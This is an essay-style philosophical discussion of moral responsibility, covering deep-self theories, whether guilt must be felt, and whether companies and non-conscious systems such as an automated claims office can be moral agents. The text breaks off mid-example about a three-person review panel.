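Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, introduces the idea with a visitor to an exhibition who smashes a sculpture for fun. The artist is rightly furious, but the fury would be misplaced if someone had pushed the visitor into the sculpture or a muscle spasm had made him knock it over. A natural explanation is that only the deliberate smashing shows anything about the visitor. Philosophers call theories built on this explanation "deep-self" theories, but disagree about what the deep self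 is.

### Desires, values and cares

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt gave a counterexample to the simplest theory of when an act is a person's own, which counts any act that comes from their strongest desire. He described a man who hates his drug addiction and tries everything to overcome it, but the craving is always too strong. The man desires the drug more than anything else, yet Frankfurt sees him as the victim of that desire.

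Frankfurt's explanation appeals to desires about desires. The addict wants both the drug and sobriety, and he wants the desire for sobriety to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. Because the addict acts against it, he does not act freely. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has desires but does not care which of them he acts on, and who is therefore not a person in the full sense.

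Gary Watson asked why a desire about a desire should represent someone any better than the original desire does. In 1975 he proposed that people act freely when they act on their values, meaning their judgments about what is worth doing. The addict judges that sobriety is worth having and the drug is not, which explains the case without a second level of desire.

But some judgments seem not to be a person's own either. Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, adapts an example from Watson about a man with a puritanical upbringing who judges that sex is sinful. The judgment may show only how others raised him. Watson counts only the judgments people make in a cool and non-deceptive moment, but this man might make the same judgment however calm he was.

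Wolf (1987) raises a different objection in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. Her example is JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up sharing his father's values and becomes just as cruel. JoJo has the desires he wants to have and acts on his values, so he meets both Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions. Wolf thinks he is still not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She therefore requires that responsible people be sane, which includes being able to tell right from wrong. She does not require them to create their own deepest selves, because nobody can do that.

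Wolf expected readers to share her reaction to JoJo. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* presents experimental data on what people think of him, and the data do not seem to support her. This weakens her argument, but there are other reasons to require an ability to see what is right. R. Jay Wallace's appeal to fairness, for example, does not depend on what most people say about JoJo.

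Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, starts from another of Frankfurt's thought experiments. A neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that would make him vote for Gore if he were about to choose Bush. Jones chooses Gore for his own reasons, so the device does nothing. He could not have voted for Bush, but he still seems responsible for his vote. Fischer compares him to a sculptor whose friend would have made an identical sculpture if the sculptor had not. The sculptor makes no difference to what kind of sculpture exists, but "he does make a statement". If Fischer is right, office B is not exempt merely because its rules left it no other decision.

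Fischer thinks that what an act expresses depends on its place in a life. He borrows David Velleman's example of ten unhappy years of marriage, which may be wasted if the couple divorce, or may be the foundation of later happiness if the marriage matures. Fischer compares acting to writing a sentence in the book of one's life, because the meaning of each sentence depends partly on the others. He admits that he has no exact account of self-expression.

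Sripada offers a more exact one, on which a person's deep self consists of what she cares about. Katya wants to catch a bus to get to class, and she wants to get to class in order to become a doctor. Behind all this is her care for people who are suffering, which has four effects:

- It motivates her to help them for its own sake.
- It makes her want to go on caring, so she would not be indifferent to a pill that erased the care.
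- It inclines her to judge that helping them is good.
- It ties her emotions to how they fare.

An act expresses a care if the care weighed in favour of that act in the process that produced it. Causing the act is not enough. For example, a father whose son is missing in Afghanistan worries until his head aches, and he takes an aspirin. His love for his son led him to take the aspirin, but taking it does not express that love.

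Sripada's account does not require people to approve of what they do. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but when slave hunters arrive, he lies to protect Jim. The lie goes against Huck's considered judgment but expresses his care for Jim, and most readers admire him for it. Theories that require reflective approval have trouble explaining this admiration.

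Reis-Dennis denies that a blameworthy act has to express anything important about the doer. In one example, a student who has drunk himself almost into alcohol poisoning goes on a racist and sexist rant. His friends may accept that he does not believe any of it and still be right to feel angry. This is a good reason to doubt that every blameworthy act expresses a commitment. But the student does have commitments, which is partly why he can be ashamed of the rant, so the example does not show that blame could make sense for something with no commitments.

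### What a system would need

We can turn these theories into requirements for a system and ask which requirements are functional, meaning that they concern only what a state or process does. A system could meet a functional requirement whether it is made of cells, clerks or computer chips.

| What a system would need | Who emphasises it | Can we state it in functional terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that last | Sripada | Yes: it keeps pursuing the same things as circumstances change |
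| A way to review them | Frankfurt, Watson | Yes: some process assesses them and can alter them |
| Influence on conduct | Frankfurt, Watson, Sripada | Yes: a change in them, or in the verdict on them, changes what it does |
| Ability to see what is right | Wolf | Partly: we can test whether its decisions match what people are due |
| Commitments that are its own | All of them | Disputed |

Sripada describes even the emotional side of caring partly by what it does. If Paul cares about children displaced by war, news of a threat to them makes him anxious, and the anxiety keeps his attention on the threat. A machine could shift its attention in the same way, whether or not it felt anything.

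### Reflection and control

In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) argues that the ability to review one's own mind does not explain why people are responsible. People control ordinary objects by thinking about how the objects should be and then changing them. On the view she rejects, people are responsible because they can control themselves in the same way. But observing oneself gives no control unless one also changes oneself, and changing oneself is an action. The view therefore explains why people are responsible for their actions by pointing to a further action, and their responsibility for that action also needs explaining.

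Control of this kind does explain another sort of responsibility, which Hieronymi calls jurisdiction. An owner is responsible for her dog's behaviour because she can manage the dog and others rightly expect her to. But if the dog chews some shoes, they can't ask for her reasons, as they could if she had damaged the shoes herself.

People have jurisdiction over their own minds as well. Suppose a member of a prize committee is not meant to know who the candidates are, but she stays in a conversation she should have left and learns that candidate four is Jones. The other members can blame her for letting herself find out, which is a complaint about how she managed herself. They can also ask why she thinks it is Jones. She is answerable for the belief because she has settled the question of who candidate four is, and she did not need to step back and manage her own mind to settle it.

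Hieronymi argues that we can reasonably resent people who could not have improved themselves by reflecting. Her example is a man who has always lived among people who take male superiority for granted, and whose attitudes nobody has ever questioned. He could not have done better by paying attention and trying harder, but a woman he treats with contempt can still reasonably resent it. A defender of reflection might reply that this resentment is unfair. Hieronymi compares it to distrust, which is not unfair to an unreliable person merely because that person cannot change.

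The comparison with distrust is weak because we can distrust a worn rope, but it makes no sense to resent one. The example of the man is much stronger. He knows what it is for someone to make a claim on him, even though he ignores the claims of women.

Hieronymi still has to explain why responsible creatures all seem able to reflect. She suggests that a creature can show someone respect or disrespect only if it can recognise that the other is entitled to expect something of it. This requires thinking about another's mind, and a creature able to do that can presumably think about its own. A cat cannot disregard its owner's claims in this sense, because it does not know that she has any.

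If Hieronymi is right, engineers could not make a system responsible just by adding a program that inspected its rules and rewrote the bad ones. The program would manage the rules as an owner manages a dog. A system without such a program might still be responsible if it could settle what people were due and recognise their claims on it.

Reflection would still matter for answering criticism. When the claimant objects to the deadline, the manager has to reconsider his own reasons. Hieronymi agrees that critical reasoning requires being able to think about one's own thoughts.

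### Measuring a commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to detect a commitment without looking for beliefs or desires. Testers choose a goal, observe how a system pursues it, and then change the system's constraints, perhaps by giving it less time, memory or food. The system is committed to the goal if, as its constraints change, it keeps pursuing the goal as well as anything with the same constraints could, switching strategies when necessary.

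The constraints under which it fails show how strong the commitment is. If F(S) is the set of constraints under which system S stops making the best use of its resources, then:

S is more strongly committed than T if F(S) is a proper subset of F(T).

In other words, T fails under every constraint that defeats S, and under at least one more. A vegan who holds out until she is starving on a desert island has a stronger commitment than one who eats meat when she is very hungry and has nothing else. But the measure cannot rank someone who gives in only when a restaurant has no other food against someone who gives in only to be polite, because neither person's set of defeating constraints contains the other's.

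The measure can also distinguish a weak commitment from a rule with an exception. Two people might both eat meat to avoid starving, although only one thinks doing so is wrong. A drug that increased their determination could lead that person to refuse the meat, but it would not change what the other did, because the other's rule already allowed meat in an emergency.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks passing this kind of test is necessary and sufficient for having a commitment. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a problem for the claim that it is sufficient. He may be resourceful, finding a new dealer when the police arrest the old one and selling his bicycle when the price doubles. By this test he is committed to taking the drug, though he hates it. The test does distinguish him from a willing addict, because only the unwilling addict would stop if a treatment strengthened his self-control. But by the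 test he is only less strongly committed, whereas he seems to have no commitment to the drug at all. Fleig-Goldstein also quotes Akeel Bilgrami's view that committed people are ready to criticise themselves when they fall short, and the unwilling addict never criticises himself for missing a dose, though he does for taking the drug.

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, pays more attention to this readiness for self-criticism, mainly as it applies to beliefs. Someone who judges that a food truck is closed should withdraw the judgment when she sees the window open again. To do the same, an artificial system would have to keep track of what it had asserted, detect conflicts with its other commitments and with new evidence, be motivated to get things right, and revise a commitment because that commitment was mistaken. Rousse contrasts this "normative revision"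 with "causal updating". A program that replies "You are right, I was mistaken" to every objection is only updating causally. A system with real commitments would sometimes defend its claim or ask for evidence.

Engineers can test whether a system stores commitments and detects conflicts. The two kinds of revision are harder to tell apart. Both have causes, since events in a clerk's brain cause her to correct a date. A more useful test is whether a system changes its position in response to sound objections but not unsound ones, even when giving in would be easier. Rousse would probably require more, but does not say how to tell whether a system has it.

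### Values that someone else installed

Even if a designed system passed all these tests, a critic could say that its commitments belonged to its designers. Gudmunsen raises a similar doubt about the autonomy of designed systems.

Nobody chooses their first values, which is a problem for this objection. A clerk may be honest because her parents praised her for owning up to things when she was small. If values that came from other people did not count as one's own, she would have none of her own.

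A critic can reply that upbringing is different from manipulation. A radical group kidnapped and indoctrinated the heiress Patty Hearst, who took part in an armed bank robbery at its direction. Sripada suggests that the robbery expressed attitudes her captors had drilled into her, not her deep self. On this explanation, the captors prevented her existing self from guiding what she did. Designers who build a new system do not displace an earlier self, so in this respect they are more like parents than kidnappers.

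But suppose the captors had made Hearst care about their cause, with all four effects that Sripada lists. Sripada defines caring without reference to its origin, so the new cares would be hers. Reis-Dennis notes that Frankfurt's and Watson's theories have similarly harsh implications for people whose values come from brainwashing. Some philosophers would accept such implications. Hieronymi says that the Betas, a social class in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, were seriously wronged by those who deprived them of the freedom to question their assumptions, but are no less answerable for what they do.

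Anyone who finds this too harsh could add a condition about how people acquired their values, but ordinary childhoods would have to meet it. JoJo's case suggests requiring that people's upbringing left them able to question what they were taught. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* describes JoJo as severely indoctrinated and treats him as someone whom standard deep-self theories wrongly hold responsible. His father left him unable to see any reason against cruelty, whereas most parents leave their children with that ability to question. This condition is close to Wolf's, and a designed system could meet it.

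Continuing control is a better reason for doubt. Suppose a mother could reset her adult daughter's values overnight, and did so whenever she disliked them. We would hesitate to call the values the daughter's own, even if she acted on them wholeheartedly the next day. In Fischer's terms, the mother would be writing much of her daughter's book. Designers are in a similar position if they rewrite a system's commitments whenever those become inconvenient.

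### Office B's commitments

Office B looks a little like Frankfurt's picture of a person, because it reviews its own rules and the reviews influence its conduct. But it is hard to find anything it cares about. If someone changed the 90 days for hospital patients to 9, the office would apply the new number just as readily, and no part of it would tend to restore the old one.

The procedure also does not detect conflicts. It gives hospital patients more time because they could not help being late, but refuses a widower who could not help being late either, and nothing in the office registers this as a problem until letters arrive. If we take fairness to claimants as the goal and make complaining harder, perhaps by closing the local post office, the procedure still relies on letters and does not check for unfair refusals in some other way.

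These failures would remain even if nobody had designed the office and its rules had developed by accident. The managers could correct many of the failures by building a procedure that searched past refusals for people who had been unable to meet the deadline. It might find the six patients who were too ill to write, and refuse the letter-writing campaign because its members had merely forgotten. It might keep searching by cheaper methods when its budget shrank, and give reasons against changing 90 to 9. If people carried out the searches, the commitment might be theirs rather than the office's, unless an organisation can have its own point of view.

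If a program did all this, office B would have much of what Sripada means by caring about the claimants. But suppose the program discovered that it had wrongly refused a man who had died before it could pay him. It might send the money to his family and search more carefully for similar cases, whereas the manager would also feel terrible.

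## Whether guilt and conscious feeling are required

The program and the manager would do much the same for the dead man's family, but only the manager would feel guilty. Some philosophers think that this difference is enough to keep the program out of the moral community, at least as a full member. Their argument has four premises:

1. Full members of the moral community must be able to hold themselves to its demands.
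2. Holding oneself to a moral demand requires a capacity for guilt.
3. Guilt is a feeling.
4. A system without conscious experience feels nothing.

If all four are true, a system without conscious experience cannot be a full member.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, reply to this argument on behalf of companies and name philosophers who hold its premises. Stephen Darwall's account of obligation includes premise 1, which he traces to the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf. Paul Russell supports premise 2 by comparing people who lack moral emotions to people who cannot feel fear. Someone without fear might be able to list the dangers around her but would lack one of the ordinary means of noticing them in time and avoiding them. Mitchell Haney uses premise 3 against companies, on the grounds that a description of what guilt does leaves out what it is like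 to feel guilty.

Premise 4 is true almost by definition, but it excludes companies only if they have no experience. Leffler's *Zombies Incorporated* lists several philosophers who allow that companies might have experience, including Eric Schwitzgebel and David Silver, though most writers on the subject doubt it.

### What guilt does

Björnsson and Hess ask what guilt contributes to moral agency and whether an organisation could have a "moral equivalent" of guilt, meaning a state that does whatever a moral agent needs guilt to do. They do not claim that companies feel guilty.

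Their example is Acme, an imaginary chemical company that has started to make steel additives. A competitor, B-Corp, publicly accuses it of polluting the river beside its plant, and a quick investigation suggests B-Corp is right.

| What guilt does in a person | What does the same job at Acme |
|---|---|
| Makes her believe that she is to blame | The board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible |
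| Keeps her attention on what she did | A consultant studies what led to the pollution |
| Turns her anger on herself | Acme formally reprimands the managers who designed the production line |
| Makes her submissive and ready to bear costs | Acme becomes almost obsequious about other environmental issues, donates to causes linked to the river and prepares to clean it up |
| Leads her to change | New policies, training and habits make the staff more careful |

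This can happen without anyone at Acme feeling guilty. The directors and staff may privately think the accusation is false and still carry out the policy, as employees often do with policies they dislike.

Indignation has a similar set of functions. An indignant person believes that someone else is to blame, keeps her attention on him, and is ready to rebuke him, avoid him or punish him. Her anger tends to ease if he shows guilt and to grow if he doesn't. Suppose a fuller investigation finds that B-Corp polluted the river and accused Acme to escape the blame. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate, and the proposals get harsher as B-Corp keeps denying everything.

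Björnsson and Hess take seriously the objection that Acme is only protecting its image, because a person who feels guilty is moved by the wrong itself and not just by fear of punishment. They answer that Acme may have a standing commitment to compensate anyone it harms, and may act on it simply because it has concluded that it did harm. The company may have first adopted this commitment to look good, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful, and that does not make a guilty person calculating.

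Guilt and indignation also help people notice what matters morally when other things compete for their attention. Acme can notice these things too, they suggest, by giving more authority to employees who are good at spotting moral trouble, just as it promotes those who are good at spotting profits. This is convincing about Acme, but those employees presumably learned to spot moral trouble partly by having feelings. A fully automated office B would have no employees whose moral sense it could rely on.

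Some victims also want the wrongdoer to suffer. Björnsson and Hess deny that guilt has to hurt, and add that a company can have something close to pain. When Acme tries to change its values, the new ones conflict with its old habits in a way that is disruptive and unwelcome to it. This is the least persuasive part of their reply. A victim who wants a wrongdoer to suffer usually wants him to suffer at the thought of what he did to her, and a conflict with old habits does little to satisfy that wish.

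The conclusion is that if a company's structure can give it beliefs and intentions, that structure can also give it the moral equivalent of guilt. Anyone who finds corporate guilt absurd could therefore deny that companies have beliefs.

### Mitsubishi's apology

LeBar doubts that a structure like Acme's could have apologized as seven Mitsubishi executives did to James Murphy in Los Angeles in July 2015. Murphy was one of several hundred American prisoners of war who had to work in the company's Osarizawa copper mine in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had heat for only two hours a day, and pneumonia killed many of them. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador offered a "heartfelt apology" to a long list of people that included prisoners of war. Many of the former prisoners in the audience, including Murphy, turned their backs and left.

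The executives met Murphy in private, away from the waiting press. One of them, Hikari Kimura, apologised for depriving the prisoners of food, water, medical treatment and sanitation, and spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". All seven stood and bowed to Murphy. He accepted the apology and said afterwards that he had not expected them to put so much feeling into it.

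LeBar thinks that this feeling mattered to Murphy as the person owed Mitsubishi's apology. Björnsson and Hess focus on what guilt does for the wrongdoer, while LeBar asks how it affects the relationship between wrongdoer and victim. Visible emotion may reassure the victim that the wrongdoer is committed to behaving better, and so help the two deal with each other again.

Comparing the two apologies is not a clean test of this idea. The ambassador was also human and may have felt everything he said. But he spoke for a government and addressed many groups at once. The executives spoke for the company that had run the mine, to a man who had worked in it, about particular things it had done to him. Murphy's remark suggests that the feeling mattered, but we cannot tell how much.

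LeBar tentatively concludes that companies can be full members of the moral community, but only with the help of people who feel things for them. He first considers Deborah Tollefsen's suggestion that employees can feel emotions on a company's behalf, as she might feel embarrassed for her husband if he slipped and fell. He objects that she can imagine being her husband, but there is nothing it is like to be Mitsubishi. He prefers Peter French's idea that a company's rules turn some of its employees' acts into acts of the company, and perhaps can do the same with feelings. Mitsubishi's executives had joined long after the war, so it would have been strange for them to feel remorse as personal guilt. But because the company authorised them to express remorse, it could count as Mitsubishi's.

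But remorse is not much like a director's signature, which binds the company whatever she feels as she signs, because it needs only authority. Suppose office B's program sends a clerk to the dead man's family with authority to be sorry, and she is sorry. The family has met someone who regrets what happened, but it would be odd to infer that the program regrets it. LeBar says his point is about how people interpret such expressions and to whom they ascribe them. That makes his point more plausible, but it also means the company still lacks the feeling that premise 3 describes.

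In a footnote, he allows that an android like Data from *Star Trek* might have silicon-based remorse, although he thinks nobody yet understands what this would involve.

### Shoemaker's paradox

In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and sent nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. People in New Orleans were furious with BP, but Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, recalls that they had trouble finding anywhere to direct their anger. Many boycotted BP-branded petrol stations, which the company had sold years before, so the boycott mostly hurt small-business owners.

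He finds a paradox in blaming companies. They seem blameworthy because they weigh reasons, make decisions and act on them. But angry blame seems not to fit when it is aimed at the company itself rather than its directors. And if nobody can fittingly blame a company, it is hard to see how it could be blameworthy.

Shoemaker infers the aim of angry blame from what makes people give it up. Psychologists have found that sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than anything else the wrongdoer does. He takes remorse to involve seeing what one did from the victim's point of view and being pained by it. Apologies and compensation help mainly as signs of remorse, which is why someone who learns that an apology was fake may take back her forgiveness. A company can apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot feel what its victims felt. Shoemaker thinks no functional equivalent could replace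 this feeling, because the victim wants the wrongdoer's acknowledgment for more than its effects.

Some philosophers would avoid the paradox by treating blame as protest. Protesters demand that someone change what they are doing, and companies can make such changes. Shoemaker replies that protest and blame can each occur without the other. Sister Helen Prejean holds candlelit vigils outside prisons to protest against executions, but she is not blaming anyone by doing so. People also blame loved ones who have simply slipped up, even though there is no disrespect to protest against.

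His own solution uses three senses of responsibility he distinguished in earlier work. Companies are answerable because they can assess reasons and revise their policies, so it is fitting to disapprove of and protest against what they do. But they are not accountable, because they lack empathy, so it is not fitting to be angry with them. The paradox disappears because companies are blameworthy in one sense and unblamable in another. Kropf reaches the same verdict on care robots.

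Suppose, though, that BP wrote to each victim, investigated the disaster thoroughly and met regularly to consider what it should have done differently. Shoemaker says there would then be nothing more to find out about whether BP was sincere. This overlooks what the board's minutes might show. The directors might have planned to stop these efforts as soon as the newspapers lost interest, or they might have made it very hard for any later board to stop them. Either discovery would reasonably change what people thought of the apology.

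He partly concedes this. Perhaps angry people really demand sincerity, and remorse is only the human way of showing it. A company could then show its sincerity by setting up an automatic response to its own wrongdoing that costs too much in the short run to dismiss as a business expense. He thinks this could make companies accountable to some extent, although none are now. This is a large concession, because it allows something with no feelings to be a fitting target of anger.

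### Moral agency without experience

Kendy Hess has also argued that companies can be moral agents of the kind Kant described without having any conscious experience. A Kantian agent acts on maxims, which are principles such as "When I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to repay it." The agent tests a maxim by asking whether it could will that everyone act on it. This one fails because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. A company can adopt a maxim as a policy, test it the same way and drop it if it fails, and none of these steps seems to require feeling.

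Kant might have hesitated to agree with Hess, since he wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead. A defender of Hess can reply that Kant was describing how the moral law influences human beings, and that it could influence a company in another way.

Companies contain conscious people, so a critic could say that a company's moral agency depends on their consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, avoids this problem by imagining a robot with no phenomenal consciousness anywhere in it, which means that there is nothing it is like to be the robot. The robot can still use information to remember, reason and decide. Semler argues that it could have four capacities that moral agency requires.

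Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but beliefs and desires don't always involve feelings. People believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything about it, and a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without longing for it.

Moral concepts are harder, because some of them seem to involve experience. Raffaele Rodogno compares someone without moral emotions to a blind person who has a device that identifies the frequency of light. She could name colours correctly, but he thinks she would not grasp their connection with moods, and so would not fully grasp what "red" means. Semler answers that she can have a partial concept of red, and can learn that people find blue calming. Similarly, the robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad, which seems enough for it to know what it must not do.

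An agent also has to respond to moral reasons, which means noticing them, counting them for or against an act, and deciding differently when they change. In Semler's example, a man can get home faster by a path on which he would injure a bystander. A robot could detect the danger, count it against the short path, and take the longer one. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons to respond to them. But people sometimes do the right thing when all their feelings favor doing something else. If we learned that a woman had made a series of good, flexible moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we would not conclude that she was unable to respond to moral reasons.

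Moral understanding, the last capacity, means grasping why something is wrong. Semler borrows a list of abilities from Alison Hills, such as following an explanation, explaining something in your own words and reaching a conclusion about a similar case. None of them obviously requires feeling. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee, and people understand that making an octopus suffer is wrong even though they don't know what its suffering is like.

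All these people are conscious, however, and Véliz explains why that might matter. In a 2021 paper she calls algorithms "moral zombies", after philosophers' zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. According to Semler, Véliz accepts that we can empathise with others without having felt every kind of pain, but thinks we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Without it, an algorithm could not care what happened to anyone. Semler notes that psychopaths, who share little of other people's distress, also have trouble governing themselves by reasons, so they may support Véliz's view less than they seem to.

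Semler admits that nothing known to exist has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that a robot could is partly speculative. But Semler asks why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough for the robot.

Suppose that visitors from another planet told us about a state they called "veth", which no human could be in. They struggled to escape it and begged others not to cause it. We could find out what caused veth, avoid causing it and explain to our children why they should avoid causing it too. This favours Semler. But we would probably be thinking of veth as something like pain, and a robot that had never felt anything would have nothing to compare it with. Véliz needs to show that we would understand why causing veth is wrong only because of this comparison. The comparison may just make the wrong easier to take seriously.

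Even if non-conscious moral agents are possible, they may be unsuited to some roles. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that we sometimes have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one when someone has to make a moral decision. This preference might seem to be prejudice in favour of our own species, since we should not mind which of two equally competent human doctors makes a decision. Semler replies that some decisions require more than moral agency, especially where they involve relationships or certain forms of responsibility. A non-conscious robot would have no felt emotions, and nobody could wrong it. For example, it might be well suited to deciding which late claims to pay, but unsuited to telling a widow that the office had cheated her husband.

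### Companies as zombies

Leffler applies the comparison with zombies to companies. Leffler defines a "standard agent" as anything with the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being, and argues that companies are not standard agents because we owe standard agents an important kind of moral concern that we do not owe companies. Leffler is more confident that we do not owe companies this concern than that any ambitious theory of corporate agency is true.

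John Hasnas has argued that if companies are agents in the way Philip Pettit describes, and everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in them, then companies ought to have the right to vote. Hasnas leaves open whether we should accept this conclusion or take it as a reason to reject Pettit's theory.

Leffler's explanation is that companies are "zombie agents", which lack experience and only mimic real agency. At best they are morally "notable", meaning that our own interests may determine how we treat them, whereas human beings command respect in their own right. We still have practical reasons to praise companies, blame them and make demands of them, because this may lead them to behave better and become more sophisticated, even if it is partly a bluff.

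This is a good argument against giving companies the moral standing of human beings, but it is less relevant to whether they have obligations. Björnsson and Hess deny that their view commits them to treating every moral agent as someone we can wrong, and Semler's robot would be a moral agent whom nobody could wrong. To deny that companies are moral agents, Leffler also needs the claim that they have no mental states of their own, only imitations. Semler's case about action is directed against one reason for believing this, namely that beliefs and desires need experience.

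### Whether the guilt has to be felt

Björnsson and Hess disagree with Shoemaker about whether the guilt that premise 2 requires has to be felt. They agree about most of the facts. Björnsson and Hess do not suppose that Acme consciously feels guilt, and Shoemaker accepts that companies can admit fault, pay compensation and reform.

Whether the premises hold depends on what "guilt" means. If it means whatever leads a wrongdoer to admit the wrong, repair it and change, premise 2 is plausible but premise 3 is false, because something other than a feeling might do all that. If it means the feeling, premise 3 is true, but premise 2 becomes the claim that nobody can hold themselves to a moral demand unless they can have that feeling, which is the point in dispute. Shoemaker offers a reason to accept this claim, based on what angry victims want. Semler concedes that an argument about the four capacities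 will not convince people who already put emotion at the centre of responsibility.

Suppose a medicine stops the manager from feeling any emotion for a year. During that year he carelessly loses a claimant's form. When he realises, he tells her, pays her what she is owed, covers her bank charges out of his own pocket and changes how he files things. She may be disappointed that he isn't upset, and Shoemaker can say that he has not given her everything an angry person wants. But the medicine surely did not release the manager from his obligations, and it would be unfair to tell him that he had not answered her.

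The manager's case counts against requiring a present capacity for guilt, either for having obligations or for answering criticism. It does not refute Véliz, because the manager remembers what it is like to be hurt and to be sorry. If Office B's program has never felt anything, it has no such memories, so Véliz could accept that what the manager did was an answer and still deny that the program had answered the dead man's family.

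## Organisations that can reply to criticism

The manager paid the claimant because he decided that refusing her had been unfair. In John Ladd's view, the manager was no longer acting as an official when he did this. In *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970), Ladd examines an ideal on which the rationality of an official's decision depends only on whether it helps to achieve the organisation's goals, not on the official's sympathies or what morality requires.

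On this view, moral wrongs can matter only indirectly, through their effect on the organisation's goals. Suppose an office's goal is to process claims quickly and within its budget. If a newspaper reports that hospital patients have lost their money, officials have to take the coverage into account, because ministers might cut the budget in response. Without the coverage, the same unfairness would have no bearing on their decisions. Ladd therefore thought an organisation was more like a machine than a person, and that it was a mistake to expect it to be honest or considerate. He also thought the conflict between this ideal and ordinary morality was one source of alienation in industrial society.

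Making fairness one of an office's goals helps less than it seems to. If the goal was to make as many fair decisions as possible, an official might unfairly refuse one woman's claim to free up time to decide three others fairly. Telling her that the office had made more fair decisions overall would not answer her complaint, which is that it owed her a fair decision.

Hannah Arendt, writing at about the same time, called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and observed that once it is fully developed, a person with a complaint has nobody left to argue with. For example, a clerk may tell a claimant that the manager set the deadline, the manager may say that it came from the ministry, and ministry officials may say that they took the office's advice. All of them can follow the claimant's argument, but none of them has the authority to act on it.

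Peter French, Deborah Tollefsen and Philip Pettit have each argued that organisations can reply to moral criticism. If none could, the only point of complaining to one would be to put pressure on it.

### Decision structures and moral address

French argued in 1979 that a company has intentions of its own because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of a chart showing who decides what, together with the company's basic policies. Suppose a company's directors vote to join a price-fixing cartel. One director may have taken a bribe and another may be afraid of the chairman, but neither motive is the company's reason for joining. If the vote followed the procedures and carried out a policy of increasing profits, French would say that the company joined to increase its profits.

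Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, objects that anyone can draw up a chart. He imagines writing one that lists himself, his reader and Boris Johnson as members of an organisation, giving himself discretion to commit crimes, and then painting graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. It would be absurd to say that the three of them did it together.

French could reply that the structure has to be one that people really use to make decisions. But this would not answer Ladd, because people could faithfully follow a structure in which only profit counted as a reason.

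Tollefsen took a different approach in 2003, starting from Strawson's reactive attitudes, such as resentment. People resent companies, churches and governments, and a woman may resent her bank while liking everyone she has met there. Tollefsen argued that this is more than a loose way of being angry with the staff. She held that some organisations are fit for moral address because they can take in a moral demand and respond to it. The resentment proves little by itself, since people also get angry at printers, but a bank, unlike a printer, may have a way of considering whether a complaint is fair.

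### Pettit's conversable company

Pettit's argument is simple to state:

1. Companies are conversable agents.
2. Conversable agents are fit to be held responsible.
3. So companies are fit to be held responsible.

A conversable agent can tell others what it believes and intends, in words they can rely on, and can respond when they point out that its conduct doesn't match what it said. The bottle robot is an agent, but nobody can converse with it. Pettit thinks a company becomes conversable by authorising people to speak for it. If a spokeswoman announces that the company will replace its faulty heaters, the other members treat her words as a commitment they have to keep. If no replacements arrive, customers can complain that the company broke its word.

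To support the second line, Pettit needs an account of what makes an agent fit to be held responsible for a choice. He gives three conditions:

- **Value relevance:** it is an autonomous agent, and the choice is between options that are good or bad, or right or wrong.
- **Value judgment:** it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge how the options compare.
- **Value sensitivity:** it has the control it needs to choose on the basis of those judgments.

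He compares these to the conditions for a serious sin in some Christian catechisms, which are grave matter, full knowledge and full consent.

Pettit's case for value judgment is also his best reply to Ladd. A group can form a judgment on anything that its members can propose and vote on. Since the members make moral judgments in their own lives, somebody can propose at a meeting that refusing hospital patients is unfair, and the others can agree. The constitution of Ladd's organisation keeps such proposals off the agenda. Pettit answers that its members could change the constitution, that few groups have such a restriction, and that society should not let people set up organisations with one.

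On this reply, the organisation Ladd describes is still possible. Pettit admits that its ability to make moral judgments may be remote, and a remote ability does little to justify blame. We don't blame a toddler just because she will probably learn to make moral judgments. So Ladd may be right about some organisations, but he has not shown that every organisation must be like the one he describes.

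Value sensitivity raises the older problem of whether a group can itself control what it does. Thomas Aquinas held that only individuals can act, and that any fault in what a group does therefore belongs to its members. If a clerk decides to send a refusal, it is hard to see how the office could also control whether the refusal is sent.

Pettit answers with the example of a flask of boiling water. The flask cracks because one molecule hits the glass hard enough in the right place. The boiling also explains the crack, because in water that hot, some molecule is almost certain to hit hard enough. Similarly, if one clerk resigns rather than send the refusals, the office's procedures pass the job to another. The office ensures that somebody sends them, and the second clerk, by agreeing, becomes the one who does. The claimant can therefore ask the office why hospital patients get refusals, and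 separately ask the clerk why she agreed to send them.

The flask example shows that two things can control the same event at different levels. It does not show that the office's control is sensitive to values, since boiling water is not sensitive to values. Office A could also pass work from one clerk to another, but it has no way to stop the refusals if they are judged unfair.

### A view that is not the majority's

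Value relevance requires the group to be an autonomous agent. For Pettit, this means that its views are not simply the sum of its members' views. He supports this with an example about voting.

Suppose office B sets up a panel of three people, Amir, Beth and Carl, to consider late claims. They agree to pay a claim if the claimant could not have sent the form on time and sent it promptly once she could. When they consider the woman who was in hospital, they vote like this:

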